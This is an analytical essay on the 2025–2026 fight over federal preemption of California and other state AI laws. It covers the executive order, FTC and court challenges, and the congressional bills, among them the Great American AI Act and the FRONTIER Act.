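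At the House hearing, supporters also pointed to Europe. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market policy group, cited figures that European businesses spend about 40 per cent of their IT budgets on complying with regulations, and that two-thirds don't understand their duties under the EU's AI Act. Sean Heather of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce said Europe would never let its member states regulate AI individually. The two points are in tension because the AI Act is a single law for the whole EU, so confusion about it is evidence against heavy regulation, not against a patchwork of state laws. Europe's uniformity also comes from a common rule, which the moratorium did not provide.

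The opponents' best reply was that Congress was offering no federal standard to replace the state laws. The privacy regulators wrote that it was "highly unusual" for Congress to preempt states without any corresponding federal law. California House Democrats objected to blocking their state's rules without a "meaningful federal alternative". John Simpson had said much the same for Consumer Watchdog about self-driving cars in 2017. The cost of 50 state regimes is a good argument for one national standard but a much weaker one for ten years with no standard, unless AI needs no special rules, as some supporters believed.

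Supporters had a stronger point about California. The R Street Institute warned that the state's bills would impose "extraterritorial regulations" on national markets, and singled out AB 1018, the bill on automated decisions. A developer that has to publish its training data for California publishes it for everyone, yet people in other states cannot vote for California's legislators. Becker approved of this effect, telling The Markup that California was "big enough that we can influence the country on our own". Opponents could answer that Congress could replace any particular rule with a better one. According to IVN, thirty-five California legislators, three of them Republicans, objected to the moratorium as a violation of federalism, but federalism also gives people in Texas or Ohio some reason to resent rules made in California.

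The argument about China was the least developed. Obernolte called a patchwork of state laws "the fastest way to secure Chinese dominance of AI", and Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group, told StateScoop that America should not "shackle its AI companies" with conflicting state rules. Writers from EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America replied in Tech Policy Press' *Debunking Myths About AI Laws and the Proposed Moratorium* that talk of a race put speed ahead of safe innovation. Neither side measured how much state laws slowed anyone down. Requiring developers to publish a summary of training data, or a doctor to sign off on a refusal of care, seems unlikely to decide a contest with China, though the vetoed SB 1047 might have mattered more.

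### AB 2655 and an older federal law

California lost one of its AI laws anyway in August 2025, when John Mendez, a federal judge in Sacramento, ruled in *Kohls v. Bonta* that section 230 of the Communications Decency Act preempted AB 2655. The law required large online platforms to remove or label certain deceptive AI-made election material around elections. X Corp., the owner of the social network X, was among the plaintiffs.

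Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and it expressly bars liability under inconsistent state laws. AB 2655 would have held platforms responsible for failing to take down or label their users' videos, which is the kind of liability section 230 rules out. The judge did not need to decide whether the law also violated free speech.

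The ruling has limited reach because Section 230 protects services from liability for other people's content. The statute gives an insurer no defence against SB 1120 and a developer no obvious grounds for withholding the data summary that AB 2013 requires. The moratorium would have covered both laws because they concern AI, regardless of who was responsible for the content.

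## Federal attempts after the Senate vote, July 2025 to December 2026

California passed roughly a dozen AI laws in 2025, more than any other state, according to The Markup's *Trump orders crackdown on state AI regulation*. A federal override would therefore have displaced more of the state's laws at the end of the year than in May. SB 53, by Scott Wiener, requires developers of frontier models to publish updates on their security protocols and protects employees who flag risks. SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, and requires their operators to make certain disclosures, issue reports and have a protocol for preventing self-harm. AB 489 prohibits chatbots from posing as licensed medical professionals, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, extends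 the state's antitrust law to pricing algorithms, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

Some campaigners wanted these laws to be stricter. CalMatters reported that child-safety groups first supported SB 243 but turned against it because they thought its sponsors had conceded too much to the industry. Two of the groups, Tech Oversight and Common Sense Media, backed AB 1064 instead. Newsom vetoed that bill, which would have barred companies from offering chatbots to children unless they could show that the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harming a child.

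No Consumer Watchdog statement on the federal attempts after the Senate vote was found, though the group may have made one. The opposition described below came from other organisations and from state officials.

### The defence bill

On 17 November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told Punchbowl News that Republican leaders were looking for another bill to carry preemption. They were considering the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. "We're still looking at trying to do that," he said in an interview that Tech Oversight (2025) reproduced two days later.

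The NDAA is attractive because Congress passes one every year and few members like to vote against it. Because it isn't a reconciliation bill, the Byrd rule doesn't apply, but Republicans would have needed Democratic votes to reach 60 in the Senate.

Within days, more than 200 opposing organisations signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), a letter to congressional leaders dated 19 November. Its best new argument was that preemption would strike down state laws with the same aim as the administration's own policy. A White House memo from earlier that year was meant to protect the public from harm when federal agencies use "high impact" AI in areas such as employment and lending.

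The letter was less convincing when it warned that a company could deliberately design a harmful algorithm and remain "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public". It quoted no bill text to support this, and the House moratorium in May had left generally applicable laws in force.

State officials also objected again. California's privacy agency, now called CalPrivacy, opposed the plan on 20 November. "We cannot afford to press pause on privacy," said Tom Kemp, its executive director (CalPrivacy, 2025). A bipartisan group of state attorneys general urged Congress to "not inject an AI moratorium" into the defence bill. They warned of AI-assisted scams, chatbots that engage children in "highly inappropriate ways", and "delusional" output that endangers people's mental health, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025).

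In early December Scalise gave up on adding preemption to the defence bill. He told reporters that it needed a coalition of its own and that the bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit", PYMNTS reported. His explanation suggests that preemption lacked the votes, though it leaves unclear whether Democrats or states' rights Republicans were the bigger obstacle. Scalise added that his party was still looking for other places to put it, because it did not want "states like California" to wreck innovation in AI.

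### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump acted about a week later. The December 2025 executive order, signed on the 11th, directs several federal agencies to put pressure on states:

- The attorney general must set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must identify "onerous" state AI laws, particularly those that make developers alter a model's output or disclose information, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Trump’s Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*.
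- States with such laws lose access to part of their BEAD money.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, must issue a policy statement on when federal law preempts state AI laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws.

The order also asks for model legislation that Congress could pass to preempt state laws. The only state law it names as an example of the problem is Colorado's AI Act, according to Gibson Dunn's *President Trump Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025). The act required companies to test and disclose AI that makes consequential decisions about people, and aimed to prevent discrimination.

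California had more AI laws at risk than any other state. CalMatters' *Trump’s new order against AI regulation hits California especially hard* listed recent California laws that federal agencies might challenge, including limits on pricing algorithms and a law that stops AI makers from blaming the technology itself when someone sues them for harm.

The funding condition revived Ted Cruz's idea of using broadband grants as leverage. The Markup reported that California could lose $1.8 billion, much of it already committed to projects that would bring internet access to more than 300,000 people. The sum at risk was probably smaller. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the condition as covering only "non-deployment" funds, the money a state has left after paying to extend its networks. But the order also directed agencies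 to consider whether they could restrict other grants.

Its exemptions caused some confusion. They cover child safety, data centre infrastructure, state governments' own use of AI and other topics to be decided later. California state senator Josh Becker, who worked on the companion chatbot law, SB 243, asked KQED, "Is that affected by this?" He noted that a large part of the law dealt with children but other parts did not. According to The Markup, the exemptions limit only the model legislation. If so, they would not prevent the task force from suing over a child-safety law, and Becker had reason to worry about all of SB 243.

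Reactions in California were hostile. Newsom said that Trump and David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, were "running a con". James Steyer of Common Sense Media accused the administration of "holding critical broadband funding hostage". Rob Bonta, whose office had sued the administration 49 times that year, said it was too early to decide whether to bring a case. "We don't sue until there's action that we can take," he told reporters.

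Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had lobbied against state regulation, welcomed the order as a stopgap until Congress passed a law. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, said the order would let builders focus on innovation "while Congress finishes the job".

### Why the order cannot override state law

An executive order instructs federal officials, but state officials don't work for the president. The Constitution makes federal statutes supreme over state law, but not the president's policy preferences. California's AI laws were therefore as enforceable on 12 December 2025 as they had been two days earlier. Alan Butler, the executive director of the privacy group EPIC, wrote that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws".

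Federal agencies can preempt state law, as car safety regulators did in the airbag case *Geier*, but only within the powers Congress has given them. Butler argued in Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that the FCC has no such power over AI companies, because its authority is limited to particular kinds of communications provider. He also doubted that the Commerce Department could attach the new condition to broadband money that Congress had already appropriated. He noted that the main aim of Cruz's provision had been to impose that kind of condition by statute, which would have been unnecessary if the department could already do it. The provision is good evidence of what Cruz believed, but a court would look at the wording of the broadband statute.

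The task force therefore needs an existing federal law, or the Constitution, to use against a state. LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* reported that Sacks pointed to interstate commerce. The argument is that AI is interstate commerce, which the Constitution puts under federal control, because developers train a model in one state, run it in a second and sell it in all fifty.

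But the Constitution gives the power to regulate interstate commerce to Congress, which had twice declined to use it against state AI laws. Under the dormant commerce clause doctrine, courts hold that the clause restricts states even when Congress has not acted, but the doctrine is aimed mainly at protectionism. A state may not favour its own businesses over those of other states, and courts occasionally strike down a neutral law whose burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits.

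Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, objected to Sacks's theory by citing a 2023 Supreme Court decision. The Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement. Nearly all the pork sold in California comes from other states, so the law's costs fell mostly on farmers elsewhere, but the Court held that this alone did not make the law unconstitutional. The ruling also weakens the legal case for the R Street Institute's complaint about California's "extraterritorial" AI rules, though the complaint may still be a good reason for Congress to act.

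The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, said that a state AI law would probably be unconstitutional if it burdened out-of-state developers while exempting local ones. It accepted that the task force might find a state law that fails the constitutional test, but predicted that the laws named in the order, and the best-known state laws on frontier AI safety, would probably survive. The prediction looks sound for California. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based there, so it would be hard to show that SB 53 protects Californian companies from outsiders.

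A weak legal theory can still be useful to the administration, because a state has to pay to defend its law and companies don't know which rules will last. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump’s Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* described the result as a "legal limbo". It faulted the administration for offering no workable alternative, and its criticism has some weight because it concedes that 50 sets of rules would be a real problem for companies.

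### What the agencies did in 2026

The White House published its legislative recommendations on 20 March 2026, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC responded the same day that the framework was "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, each challenged Colorado's AI Act in court. No judge ruled on the merits of either suit before the state changed the law. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. In EPIC's view, the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

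The suits probably helped the administration get what it could not get from Congress, by making it easier for Colorado to repeal the stricter duties. But Colorado's legislature had already amended the Act once, and local businesses had been asking for changes since 2024. The episode shows that a state may back down without a court deciding whether the federal government was right. That matters in California, where legislators had been considering a similar law on automated decision systems, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1018.

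On 1 July, the FTC's commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. According to Broadband Breakfast, the draft treats a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", a theory known as conflict preemption.

1. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers.
2. Some state laws against discrimination by algorithms may lead a developer to change what its model would otherwise have produced.
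3. If the original output was accurate, the changed output may mislead the people who rely on it.
4. The developer then cannot obey both laws, and the state law gives way.

The theory depends mostly on its second and third steps. A duty to test a hiring program for bias, or to tell applicants that a company uses such a program, doesn't require anyone to produce a false answer. A developer might also remove a bias because it made the program less accurate. The theory would fit a state law that ordered models to give untrue answers, but it's a poor fit for testing and disclosure rules, including AB 2013's requirement to publish a summary of training data.

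EPIC's comments of 31 July made the more basic objection that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law." A policy statement explains how an agency interprets the law. Courts may find its reasoning persuasive, but it doesn't bind them as a statute would. The proposal also came about seven weeks after Colorado replaced the law that had prompted it.

California continued to legislate on AI despite these federal attempts. By the end of its session on 31 August 2026, the legislature had passed another large set of AI and privacy bills, on subjects including employment decisions, chatbots, health care and children's safety. The bills still needed the governor's signature as of 4 September, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

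### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, who had helped draft the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, who had opposed it, released a 269-page draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It was the first major bipartisan attempt at a bargain. The bill would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

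Unlike the moratorium, the draft offered federal rules in exchange. Large developers would have had to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft also required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that the draft would write existing federal AI programmes into law.

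The draft addressed the objection that Congress was replacing state laws with nothing, but it satisfied few people. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

On 18 June more than 130 organisations, including the Consumer Federation of America and Public Citizen, asked congressional leaders to reject the AI preemption bill. In their letter, announced in Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026), they wrote that states had taken care to avoid a patchwork of laws, and that the few regulatory bills to pass were "intentionally harmonized, not conflicting". They objected to freezing that work for three years at "the very moment the technology is moving fastest".

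Demand Progress went further. Colin McGlynn, an adviser there, said the draft would stop state laws that were "the only legal safeguards" against chatbots flirting with children, pornographic deepfakes and AI that makes life-or-death decisions about health. The phrase Law360 quoted is narrower. It would almost certainly have covered SB 53, which regulates model development, and probably AB 2013. But AB 489 is about what chatbots claim to be, AB 325 is about prices, and SB 1120 is about how insurers decide on treatment, so California would have had a good argument that none of these targets model development.

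SB 243 is harder to classify. It regulates companies that operate chatbots, but an operator may have to retrain the underlying model to stop it from encouraging self-harm, so a company could have argued that the law regulated development.

### The bills in December 2026

Congress made no decision before the November elections. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). Later that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that only one, a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs, had a plausible chance of action before the elections.

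Obernolte and Trahan also have a narrower bill before the House, the FRONTIER Act. Its preemption clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits or incident reporting. It expressly preserves generally applicable laws, rules for businesses and individuals that use AI, protections for minors and conditions on what state governments buy. AB 489, SB 1120 and SB 243's rules for children would have a much clearer defence under this text than under the June draft. SB 53 would still be vulnerable to preemption because it deals with transparency about risks, although the word "new" might protect it because it is already in force.

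On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would remove most of that danger. The revision would use "floor preemption", which would leave stronger state laws in force. Consumer Watchdog had asked Congress for a federal floor on privacy in 2022 and 2024.

A federal floor is easy to apply when both laws set a number. If federal law gives a developer 15 days to report an incident and California gives it 10, California's rule is stricter. It is harder to compare a state law that requires faster reports with a federal law that requires more audits, and Broadband Breakfast raised the question of who would decide which is "more protective". If courts decide, developers could still challenge SB 53 and the state would still have to defend it.

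Two other proposals would also leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The MONITOR Act, by Senator Adam Schiff of California, would require federal approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Trahan's bill is the mildest of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

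None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves the chances that it will pass minimum federal standards that states can exceed. But any bill also has to get through the Senate and past a president who called for a single national standard in his own framework. Minimum standards would conflict with that goal because California could keep adding to its rules.
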